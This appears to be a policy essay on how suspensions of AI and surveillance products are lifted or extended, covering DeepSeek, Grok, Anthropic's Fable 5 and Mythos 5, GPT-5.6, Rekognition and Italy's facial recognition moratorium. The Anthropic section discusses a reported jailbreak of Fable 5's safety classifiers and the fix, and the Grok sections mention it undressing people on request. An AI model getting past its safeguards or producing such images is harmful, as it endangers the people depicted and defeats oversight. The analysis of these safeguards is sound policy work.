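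Downloads of DeepSeek's app resumed in South Korea on April 28, after 72 days. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that DeepSeek had partly accepted the PIPC's recommendations.

| What the PIPC asked for | Position on April 28, 2025 |
|---|---|
| A privacy policy in Korean | Published in March; revised on April 28 with a supplement for South Korea |
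| A way to refuse the use of prompts for training | In place since March |
| A legal basis for sending data abroad | Policy names four recipients, three in China and one in the United States, and lets users refuse the transfer |
| Identification and deletion of children's data | Age checks added; policy says the service is not for children under 14 |
| Immediate deletion of the prompts already sent to Volcano | Unverified; the PIPC was waiting for documents |

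DeepSeek had completed the first two remedies. It had only partly complied on transfers abroad, because it gave users a right to refuse, which is weaker than the prior consent the PIPC had criticized it for not obtaining. The main unresolved remedy was the deletion of old prompts, though there is no sign that DeepSeek refused to do it. The PIPC had also recommended that the company appoint a domestic representative and improve its systems' security, but The Asia Business Daily's account of the return mentions neither.

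DeepSeek seems to have decided for itself when to bring the app back. Profit reported that, according to the PIPC, the company chose to do so after implementing at least some of the recommendations. The PIPC could pursue the rest under Korean law. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the same effect as a formal correction order, and the company would have to report on how it had carried them out. The PIPC issued a further finding on November 27, 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded. It is unclear whether the PIPC ever confirmed that the old prompts were gone.

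### What the regulators gained and gave up

The most obvious reason to accept a promise is that it can restore access sooner. Most people use a chatbot for lawful purposes, and every day of a block deprives them of it. The three Grok blocks lasted five, 12 and 22 days, compared with 29 for ChatGPT in Italy, where OpenAI had to report seven measures as complete before it could return. But X had announced its main restrictions on January 14, before the Philippine block began and a week before any government restored access. The first two blocks may have contributed to that announcement, along with complaints from Britain, India, France and the European Union. After it, the governments obtained mostly assurances, and those they made public were too general to show whether X had agreed to anything new.

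Keeping Grok blocked would also have given people only limited protection, because Malaysia had left the rest of X open. A user abroad could still make a sexualized image of a Malaysian woman and post it where other Malaysians would see it. A regulator that knows this has less reason to wait for proof before lifting a block.

Another argument is that a company that expects to return will keep talking to the regulator. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) credits the PIPC's continued talks with DeepSeek for bringing the company into compliance and back into the app stores within ten weeks, and contrasts this with Italy, where DeepSeek denied that EU law applied to it. The comparison gives the argument some support, but DeepSeek had admitted fault in South Korea before the suspension was announced, so the PIPC was dealing with a more cooperative company from the start. DeepSeek also added the opt-out,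 translated its policy and reported an end to the prompt transfers while new downloads were still stopped, so the case is good evidence for combining talks with a suspension but much weaker evidence for lifting one on a promise.

The third argument is that a regulator gives up little by lifting a block if it can impose a new one. Governments had shown that they could act fast. The MCMC blocked Grok eight days after its first notice, and the Philippine telecommunications regulator did so less than 24 hours after the government asked. But a threat is weaker than a block already in force, because once the block is lifted, the company loses the market only if the regulator discovers a failure and then decides to act on it. The company may reasonably think that either is unlikely.

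The threat also works only if it is clear what would break the promise. X told Indonesia it would strengthen its technical safeguards, and almost any change to Grok would fit that description. xAI gave the Philippines a much clearer pledge, to end all content manipulation, but the DICT then accepted narrower measures instead. If Grok had produced a bikini picture in Manila the following week, xAI would have broken its pledge but not necessarily fallen short of what the DICT had approved.

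A new block may also have become harder to impose in Indonesia. *印尼社群內容下架的監測統計與通訊部的回應* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Court ruled in September 2026 that the government must give notice before it cuts off access, and that in November the ministry was preparing a procedure for public notices. The article is about social media posts, and the ruling may not extend to a whole service such as Grok. If it does, X would have some warning before a new block and could offer further promises.

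Regulators can keep applying other pressure after they restore access. Malaysia had appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings against X. The European Commission never blocked Grok, but it opened a formal investigation on January 26, after X had announced its restrictions. The investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). The Philippines, by contrast, ended its block and its investigation on the same day, leaving only monitoring.

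The main objection to lifting on promises is that the regulator gives up its strongest leverage before the company has proved anything. The Grok cases support this objection because compliance would have been easy to test. Reuters used nine reporters and 98 requests to show that Grok still undressed people on demand. A regulator could have run the same test from local accounts, on X and on Grok's own website, and restored access only if Grok rarely fulfilled such requests. This would have taken a few days, so urgency does not explain why none of the three governments published such a test before restoring access. The CICC may have run one, but without a method or a result, nobody else can judge whether it was right to be satisfied.

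The objection is weaker in the DeepSeek case. Nobody can test from outside whether a company in China has deleted old prompts from its servers. However long the PIPC waited, it would have had to rely on documents from DeepSeek or Volcano, and keeping new users away from the app would not have helped people whose prompts were already there. It made sense to pursue deletion through a reporting requirement, provided that the PIPC followed up.

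## Lifting by negotiation when no conditions were published

In June 2026 the US government suspended two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without publishing any condition for their return. By contrast, the governments that blocked Grok had told X publicly what they objected to, and Italy had given OpenAI a written list of remedies. The US suspension stopped models that customers were already using, unlike Anthropic's own training delay of late 2026. The public learned most of what the government had obtained only when the suspension ended, after 18 days of negotiation.

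### Release and withdrawal, June 9 to 12

Anthropic released both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them.

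According to Dawn, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before the release. A week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. Perez points out that the order expressly does not authorize any mandatory clearance of new models.

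On the evening of June 11, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told administration officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. An official said that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

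At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement would apply "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

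The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. When Dario Amodei called Lutnick back to say that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

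The order therefore had a scope and a verifier, the Commerce Department, but no expiry date, so it would continue by default. It demanded no remedy, set no condition for lifting, and was vague even about its trigger. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that he gave no details of the danger. The only way out he described was to apply for a licence, and Anthropic could not know what would make an application succeed.

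### Talks and staged return

Anthropic's technical staff met US officials almost every day, by video at first and in Washington from June 15. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company at first wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency disagreed. Anthropic made further changes, and the heads of several agencies gradually approved them. If this account is accurate, the government did more checking than the public record shows for any of the three Grok blocks, since its experts examined a proposed fix and rejected it.

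On June 26 Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, writing in a second letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these partners were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's own could also use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

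The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Some control over Mythos 5 remained after the formal lifting, as Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners, in the United States and abroad, could have the model.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. The government knew exactly which organizations would use it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so Fable 5's return depended much more on how well its safeguards worked. Perez notes that the return was staged and conditioned on evidence, but only the stages are well documented. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that on the day of the lifting it was still unclear which technical or policy changes had met the department's concerns.

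The suspension was short even though no conditions were published. By comparison, ChatGPT was offline in Italy for 29 days, and OpenAI had a list of conditions for more than half of that time. Both Anthropic and the US government had strong reasons to settle. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing after investors valued it at $965 billion, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the listing. The government risked damaging confidence in the whole American AI industry. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A small company with a less widely used product might have waited much longer for a meeting.

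### The new classifier and the wider commitments

The technical remedy was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognize the behaviour Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

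The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Users had complained before the suspension that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, and the remedy made this worse for people who had nothing to do with the bypass. Anthropic has promised to reduce these false alarms but has not published how common they are.

Lutnick obtained three commitments from Anthropic in addition to a repair. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them from the letter of June 30, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments. In its announcement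 that day, Anthropic also offered government evaluators early access to new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

| What Anthropic did or promised | Connection with the reported bypass | Status on June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Direct: it blocks the reported technique | In place |
| Finding and addressing security risks proactively | Partial: it also covers bypasses nobody has found yet | Promised |
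| Reporting serious bypasses and malicious activity to the government | Partial: it would help officials learn of similar problems | Promised |
| Protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Weak: it extends to models that did not yet exist | Promised, without published terms |
| Early government access to new models and their safeguards | Weak: it concerns later releases | Promised, as an extension of earlier testing |
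| Staff and computing power for joint research | None | Promised |

The classifier was the only completed remedy. The rest were commitments, and they were vaguer than those Meta made in Brazil, where the regulator had insisted on a timetable. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick described Anthropic's commitment as one to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. It is hard to know what would breach such a commitment, yet a breach could take the models offline again.

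### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, giving the administration's account, said the bypass opened up something that could operate as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026) that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to resolve the issue.

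Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. It tested several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the tests described in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

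Many security specialists agreed with the company. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that more than 80 executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions and saying the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it". Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents.

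Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported results added little to what attackers could already do, and Perez notes that the government has disclosed no specific finding to the contrary. But officials seem to have been worried about what the model could do without its safeguards. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, even a bypass with trivial results would matter, because it might mean a more serious one was possible.

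Anthropic responds that it deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin around the dangerous ones. A minor bypass can therefore get some of these requests through without coming near the capabilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. Before the launch, the company, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful uses.

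Tests could settle whether the reported bypass was isolated, and CAISI has run some. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with an emergency order against the old ones, but it is the company's summary of a government body's opinion. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had been based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon. Without that evaluation, outsiders have only Anthropic's measurements. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, reasonably left open whether the order reflected a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response.

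### Whether the remedy matched the trigger

If the bypass of Fable 5 triggered the suspension, the classifier was a close match, since it blocks the reported technique and leaves the model otherwise available. It does not rule out other bypasses, but no remedy could have. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that a model nobody can misuse is unattainable in practice, and Anthropic wrote much the same when it launched Fable 5. Requiring perfect safeguards before lifting the suspension would have amounted to a permanent ban.

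The bypass explains much less about Mythos 5, because it defeated safeguards that Anthropic had put on Fable 5 for the public, whereas the users of Mythos 5 were selected organizations that already had access with fewer safeguards. The government had a separate complaint about Mythos. A few weeks earlier it had threatened export controls after learning that an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to the model, according to the White House. The source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked this access without needing the threat. A list of approved American users fits this complaint well, so the complaint may be why Mythos 5 came back with such a list.

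The remedy poorly matches the concern that Lutnick put in writing, which was use by foreign military intelligence. According to Axios, Anthropic was keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries before the order. After July 1, foreign users could use Fable 5 again, and the new classifier treats their requests like anyone else's. The government presumably concluded that the improved safeguards made the model safe enough for people of any nationality. If so, users' nationality was never the central problem. It determined the scope of the order because export control law is about foreigners.

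Some officials instead blamed Anthropic's behaviour for the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quoted a senior official saying much the same. The promises to cooperate and report problems make sense as a remedy for this, but a regulator cannot test a company's attitude as it can test a classifier. Another source suggested that, if perfect safeguards proved impossible, the matter might come down to an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling safe and happy. Whether Anthropic had met that condition would depend entirely on how the people in charge felt.

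There is a case for asking for more than the repair. Someone will find another bypass, in this model or the next, and government testers who see a new model before its release may catch the flaw before millions of people use it. Early access might well do more for safety than the classifier. Anthropic also had few objections in principle to early testing. It had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and wanted Congress to make such arrangements mandatory for every frontier developer.

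The problem is how the government obtained these promises. The executive order had left cooperation voluntary, but Anthropic agreed to cooperate on future models while two of its products were offline, and the threat of renewed controls backs the agreement. The government had used a fault in one product to change how the company would release later ones. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

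### Criticism of the method

Lawyers doubted that export controls allowed the order. Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited a provision that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that covers goods and technology that could reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

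People who use Fable 5 send it requests over the internet and never receive a copy of the model. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export control bureau treated remote access to software as outside its rules, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill to extend the rules to remote access was still before Congress, which suggests legislators thought the existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rule on military intelligence covers a defined set of countries, while the order applied to every foreign national. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face but called the result a "standardless export letter".

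An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. By negotiating, Anthropic got its models back faster than it probably would have through a lawsuit, but without settling the legal question for the next company that receives such a letter.

Other critics objected to the procedure. Kessler confirmed that no other agency had formally reviewed the letter before it went out, and said the law did not require it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, described export control as the administration's fastest and "least answerable" instrument.

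The suspension also interrupted security work. Companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, and Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*) that the halt shortened the time they had left to do so. Businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks.

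Officials could have published a lifting condition without helping attackers. They could have announced, for example, that Fable 5 would return once CAISI had found that the reported technique failed in 99 of 100 attempts. Customers and allied governments would then have known what they were waiting for. Officials did have a good reason to keep the details of the technique from the public, because a description would have helped attackers. A dangerous bypass would also call for a response within hours, and ordinary rulemaking takes months. But neither point explains why officials told Anthropic so little at first or why they never published a lifting condition.

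Anthropic had accepted in its statement of June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it did so through a transparent process set out in law. Its main objection was to the standard. If one narrow bypass was enough to recall a model, it argued, no company could release a new one. By the day of the lifting it had started to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

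- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily other people could find it.

The companies that would have to follow the scale are writing it, and by Anthropic's argument about weaker models, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. Still, a government could adopt a similar scale and announce in advance which scores would justify a suspension and how far the score must fall before it ends. *The Once and Future Fable 2* similarly argues that a government that has not planned how to take down a model or arrange a pause may do it anyway, and do it badly.

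### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cyber security and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and gave GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners on June 26, the same day Mythos 5 partially returned.

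Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the limit as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements from August 2024. But the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost both its models, and a person familiar with that order had already told Axios that it would stop companies from defying the White House. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default", and that it was taking a short-term step towards broader availability "in the coming weeks".

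The limit ended on July 9, after 13 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, attributes the postponement to the government's concerns about cyber security. It is less clear whether those concerns were resolved. Lutnick had announced that his department had analysed and approved Fable 5, so that suspension ended in a lifting, though he explained little. OpenAI may have satisfied officials in the same way during its daily technical discussions with them, or the few weeks it had agreed to wait may simply have passed. Without a published condition, nobody outside those discussions can tell whether the end of the GPT-5.6 limit was a lifting or a quiet reversal.

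## Suspensions that outlast their stated term

OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 ended within the few weeks the company had announced. Other temporary halts have run years past their first end date because the issuer removed the date or kept postponing it. An extension is *indefinite* when work towards lifting the halt has stalled, so repeated renewals can count even though each has an end date.

Suspensions outlast their stated term for three main reasons, which often occur together. Lifting the suspension may depend on a third party, such as a legislature, that neither imposed it nor suffers from it. Renewing it may take much less effort than settling the question behind it. Or those with the power to end it may gain nothing by doing so.

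### Amazon's halt on police use of Rekognition

Amazon's Rekognition is a cloud service that analyses images and video and can match a face against a database of photographs. On June 10, 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would bar police from using the service's facial recognition for one year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company wrote that it favoured stronger regulation and hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Organizations such as Thorn could still use Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children.

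Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in response to a political crisis, without acknowledging a fault in the product. It disputed a study that found Rekognition struggled to determine the gender of people with darker skin (Common Dreams, 2021). It promised no changes to the software and didn't make lifting the suspension conditional on a new law. If Amazon had done nothing more, police could have used the service again in June 2021, whatever Congress had done by then.

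Congress passed no such rules that year. A Democratic police reform bill would have limited federal law enforcement's use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*. The bill never became law. On May 18, 2021, about three weeks before the halt was due to expire, Amazon extended it "until further notice". Courthouse News reported that the company confirmed the extension without elaborating.

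The extension removed the suspension's only end date and set no condition for lifting it, so police use would remain suspended until Amazon decided otherwise. Amazon may still have been waiting for Congress to act, but it didn't say so.

Amazon also had little to gain from ending the halt. Facial recognition was still sensitive, and the ACLU, a civil liberties organization, had campaigned against sales to the police for more than two years before the halt began. The police could get the technology elsewhere, so they had less reason to press Amazon. When the ACLU welcomed the extension, it asked governments to end police use "regardless which company is selling it".

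The halt's scope since then is less clear. In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the department's inventory of AI projects listed an FBI project with Rekognition in its "initiation" phase. Computer Weekly identified it as Project Tyr and described the FBI as already using Rekognition. Neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to facial recognition. Rekognition has other functions, such as recognizing objects, so the inventory entry doesn't prove that Amazon broke its promise.

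The report also revived a question that Amazon left unanswered in 2020, when Courthouse News asked whether "police" included federal law enforcement. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory makes that question more pressing. According to FedScoop, the US Marshals Service, a federal law enforcement agency, is considering Rekognition to prevent duplicate records in one of its databases. The project had not been deployed, but FedScoop discusses it among the department's uses of facial recognition. If it goes ahead, it will be compatible with the halt only if Amazon's definition of police use excludes federal agencies or record-keeping.

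Amazon does not appear to have announced an end to the halt, which is officially still in force more than five years after its first expiry date. Because the company never published a precise scope, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the halt intact or narrowed it.

### Microsoft's condition without a date

The day after Amazon's announcement in 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law. According to AI Business (2021), IBM gave up its general-purpose facial recognition tools. It later returned to the field.

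Amazon's original halt had an end date but no condition for lifting it. Microsoft's pledge set a condition instead of a date, so it has no term to outlast, and Microsoft never has to renew it or explain again why it is needed. But outsiders at least know what Microsoft is waiting for, which they haven't known about Amazon since May 2021.

There is a good argument for a condition of this kind when the company can't solve the problem itself. Microsoft could make its software more accurate, but only lawmakers can decide whether an officer needs a warrant to search for a face, or what redress someone is owed after a wrongful arrest.

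Congress has no particular reason to satisfy the condition. Lawmakers lose nothing while Microsoft stays out of a market that other companies serve, and some of the people most concerned about facial recognition don't want a law that would permit it. After Amazon's extension, Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called on Congress to ban the technology. For anyone with that aim, a law permitting it would be worse than no law, because Microsoft could then start selling. A condition that depends on a third party can therefore give the product's opponents a reason to prevent the condition from being met.

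It is also unclear which law would be enough. Smith wanted one grounded in human rights, but Microsoft itself would judge whether a statute qualified. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre described the 2020 bill as dealing with federal law enforcement. If it had passed, the United States might have had a national facial recognition law that left most city police departments free to use the technology as before. Microsoft could then have declared its condition met or kept waiting without breaking its pledge.

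### Italy's renewals

In December 2021, Italy's parliament suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in public places and places open to the public. According to the text in Gazzetta Ufficiale (2021), Italy's official journal, the suspension would last until legislation on the subject came into force or until December 31, 2023, whichever came first. Anyone who violates the suspension risks a fine under data protection law.

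The moratorium has wide exceptions for law enforcement. Authorities may use these systems to prevent or prosecute crimes if the Garante gives a favourable opinion, though courts and prosecutors don't need one for their judicial work. The moratorium is strictest for everyone else. The owner of a cinema or supermarket may not install such cameras at all, as Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of civil society groups, points out. The coalition also says it can't check how the police use facial recognition, because the authorities have repeatedly refused its requests for information, citing state secrecy.

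Parliament has extended the moratorium twice, first to the end of 2025 and then to the end of 2027. The second came in the omnibus decree that the government issues around the end of each year to postpone expiring deadlines. Riccardo Magi, an opposition member, proposed the facial recognition extension, and Parliament added it while turning the decree of December 31, 2025, into permanent law.

That law is dated February 27, 2026, was published on February 28, and came into force the next day, according to Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 27 febbraio 2026, n. 26* (2026). The moratorium had expired on December 31, so it seems to have lapsed for two months before parliament revived it, unless the new date applied retroactively. During the gap, the GDPR would still have restricted a supermarket's use of biometric data, but no specific suspension would have applied. The coalition's statement describes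 an extension and doesn't mention a gap.

The procedure shows how easy renewal can be. In a dossier on the decree's costs, the Senato, the upper house, covers the facial recognition clause in a few lines between a rule on deputy clerks in small towns and one on leave for police union representatives. The same decree extended a recruitment list for firefighters for the fifth time. Deputati PD, the parliamentary group of the opposition Democratic Party, complained that the decree turned extension into an ordinary method of government. The complaint was not about facial recognition in particular, but it fits the moratorium well. A single clause can extend the moratorium by changing a year in an existing statute, but deciding who may scan faces in public, and with what safeguards, requires a separate law.

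Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for someone else to act, but the Italian parliament had made the lifting of its moratorium depend on legislation that it could pass or authorize itself. It postponed the deadline twice instead. The deadlines may have kept the subject on the agenda, but they didn't lead to the law.

### Whether the 2026 decree ends Italy's moratorium

On August 4, 2026, the government did approve a decree with rules on facial recognition, but for a different reason. A 2025 law had authorized it to adapt Italian law to the EU's AI Act, which bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. The Act allows narrow exceptions, but only in countries whose national law authorizes them.

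The June draft, published in the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), provided for three kinds of police use.

| Use | Permitted purpose | Faces in the reference database | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, for prevention and searches | Preventing a specific serious threat; finding missing people and victims of certain crimes | People the police are looking for | A prosecutor, for up to 15 days at a time |
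| Live, in a criminal case | Confirming the identity of suspects in listed serious crimes or locating them; finding fugitives and certain victims | People the police are looking for | A judge, for up to 15 days at a time |
| After an offence, at venues and events | Identifying someone already under suspicion | Everyone who entered, for seven days | The police officer in charge |

The last of these was the most controversial. In *Relazione per l'audizione* (2026), his evidence to parliament, the lawyer Micozzi objected that the police would store a biometric template, a numerical description of a face, for every visitor before anyone had committed a crime. He suggested that they keep ordinary video for a short time and create templates only for suspects. The government changed this part before approving the decree. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche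 modifica* (2026) reported that the changes limited the use of data collected in public places and strengthened judicial control. The changes followed a warning from the EU, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026).

These rules probably do not satisfy the moratorium's condition. Parliament suspended facial recognition until there was legislation on "the subject", and the moratorium covers shops, cinemas and town councils as well as the police. The draft regulated only police use, which already had an exception. Venue managers and event organizers could install the cameras, but they had to lend them free of charge to the police for their exclusive use. On the most natural reading, the moratorium on private use therefore continues until December 31, 2027.

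Someone could still argue that a decree on facial recognition counts as legislation on the subject and therefore ends the whole moratorium when it takes effect. The 2021 statute does not specify who verifies this. If a supermarket chain installed facial recognition cameras on the basis of that argument, the Garante or a court would have to decide afterwards whether the moratorium had ended.

### Worldcoin in Spain

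Worldcoin's suspension in Spain outlasted its term but did not become indefinite. The project, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to give them digital proof that they are human, and it rewarded them with cryptocurrency. On March 6, 2024, the Spanish data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting and using personal data in Spain. People had complained that the company gave them too little information, scanned minors and did not let them withdraw their consent.

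The GDPR limits urgent measures to three months, so the authority could not impose its suspension "until further notice", as Amazon had done with its own. In early June, shortly before the order expired, the company subject to it made a legally binding commitment to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or until Bavaria's data protection authority reached a final decision, whichever came first. The Bavarian authority was leading the case under the EU's one-stop shop.

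Like Amazon's and Microsoft's halts, this one now depended on a third party. But the Bavarian authority was already investigating and was legally required to finish, whereas Congress had no duty to regulate facial recognition. The end-of-year date also protected the company if Bavaria took too long. The Bavarian authority issued its decision in December 2024, ordering the company to delete some of the data and to give people a proper way to have their data erased.

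Unlike the companies in the Grok and DeepSeek cases, which made promises in order to return, this company promised to stay away. It may have seen little value in reopening for a few months while its main regulator was still deciding whether its methods were lawful. Because the suspension had a time limit, Spain needed either the company's agreement or a further legal step to keep the halt in place. The resulting agreement specified both an event and a date.

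### Prudence or an unjustified ban

The best reason to extend a halt is that the danger is still there. When Amazon extended its moratorium, Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said the threats from police use of facial recognition "are identical today", according to the ACLU of Washington (2021). He pointed to false arrests of Black men after errors by the technology. Amazon's one-year term was a wrong guess about how quickly Congress would legislate, not evidence that the technology would be safer in June 2021. If the halt had ended on schedule, it would have lapsed as California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras did.

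The extension also weakened an earlier suspicion about Amazon. In June 2020, advocacy groups called the one-year halt a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). If Amazon had only wanted to wait for the protests to fade, it could have resumed sales a year later without breaking its word.

The argument for extension is similar in Italy. Without the moratorium, general data protection law would be the main protection against facial recognition in shops and other private premises. The Rete Diritti Umani Digitali considers that protection too weak and welcomed the extension as a minimum safeguard, although it wants a complete ban.

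The objection to extensions is that they can turn a temporary measure into a ban without anyone having to argue for one. Amazon gave no reason for its extension in May 2021. Italy's legislators could change the date in a decree full of unrelated deadlines, without first showing that the moratorium was still proportionate. People who want to use the technology have no specific argument to answer. A shop owner can't get the Italian moratorium lifted by proving that their system is more accurate or deletes faces within seconds, because the condition for lifting it concerns legislation, not the quality of the system.

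An indefinite halt is also a poor substitute for a ban if the danger warrants one. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, made this criticism of Amazon's extension in S.T.O.P. (2021). Amazon can resume sales whenever it likes, without approval from a court or legislature. The halt may also make legislation seem less urgent, since the most prominent company has already stopped sales.

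How much justification an extension needs depends on who issues it. Amazon has no general duty to sell software to the police, and its decision binds only itself and its customers. It can reasonably withhold a product because it is unsure how the police would use it. A state that forbids everyone to use a technology restricts people who may have done nothing wrong, so it owes them a reason each time it extends the restriction. Perez recommends that an authority should have to show necessity again before renewing an emergency order, and this applies at least as strongly to Italy's moratorium.

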